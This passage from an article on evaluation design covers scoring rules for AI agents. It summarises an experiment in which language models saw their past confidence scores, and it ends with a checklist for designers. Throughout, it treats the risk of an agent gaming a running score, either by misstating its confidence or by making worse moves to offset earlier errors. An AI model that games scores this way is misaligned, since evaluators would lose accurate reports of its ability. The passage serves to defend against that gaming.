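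If calibration must count towards the rank, the designer can subtract an allowance for bad luck from the calibration error before adding the squared error, as Gokul and colleagues do.

### When a visible record helps

Designers don't have to hide an agent's record in order to keep it honest. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, had language models play a 50-round game of four-choice questions in which they stated their confidence in each answer. If a model states a confidence of $c$, it scores

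$$\log_2(4c)\ \text{if right},\qquad \log_2\!\left(\tfrac{4(1-c)}{3}\right)\ \text{if wrong}.$$

The rule is strictly proper, meaning that an agent maximizes its expected score only by reporting its actual confidence. A confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, scores zero whether the answer is right or wrong. The game multiplies the scores by 30 for readability, so an answer given with 90% confidence earns 55 points if right and loses 87 if wrong. Because the total is the sum of the round scores, a large loss in one round doesn't change the best confidence to report in the next.

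The researchers then showed each model its full game history before asking it questions from other tests. The history listed every confidence, result and score, along with a running total and a label such as "overconfident". Across four models and three tests, the history alone reduced the average ECE from 0.311 to 0.279 and the Brier score from 0.318 to 0.288. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the ECE to 0.166, and adding the history reduced it further to 0.130. Most of the total improvement in ECE therefore came from the reasoning, but the history helped both with and without it.

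The fall in the Brier score matters because an agent that sacrificed accuracy to balance its old errors would tend to raise it. But these models were so overconfident at first that lowering their confidence would have lowered the score whether they were trying to offset their earlier overconfidence or had learned from it.

A comparison of scoring rules suggests that the models used the history as information rather than trying to maximise the score. Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a rule that awards $c-0.25$ for a right answer and deducts the same amount for a wrong one. This second rule isn't strictly proper, although they describe both rules that way. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.2\,(c-0.25)$, so it does best by stating the highest confidence allowed. Yet the average ECE differed by only 0.011 between the two rules. The experiment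 shows that a visible record can improve calibration, but it doesn't test how a model behaves when trying to raise a running total.

An agent doesn't need a long history of past results. On one mathematics test, Llama-3.1-8B had a lower (better) expected calibration error (ECE) after 10 rounds than after 50. On an academic test, extending the game from 50 rounds to 100 raised its ECE from 0.329 to 0.382. A designer can therefore give an agent a short, separate practice record and hide the results of the scored run until the end.

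### An order of decisions

1. Decide whether earlier results should affect later tasks. If they shouldn't, reset the agent between tasks, including its files.
2. If the agent must keep its memory, rank on a sum of per-step scores or on a final quantity that somebody actually wants, such as cash. Fix the number of steps in advance and count skipped ones. For probabilities, use a proper score.
3. Test the formula before running any agent. Write down a record with a large early error and calculate whether a worse next step could improve the total, then repeat with the error reversed. Include good and bad records, since the Sharpe and Sortino ratios fail on different ones.
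4. Publish calibration, average signed error and risk-adjusted return in separate columns.
5. If one of these has to affect the rank, withhold results until the run ends, and make sure that the agent can't find them elsewhere. If it needs the results to do its work, use a measure that makes honesty nearly optimal and state how much miscalibration the measure can miss.
6. Check a random sample of entries against their sources, and choose the sample after the agent has finished.
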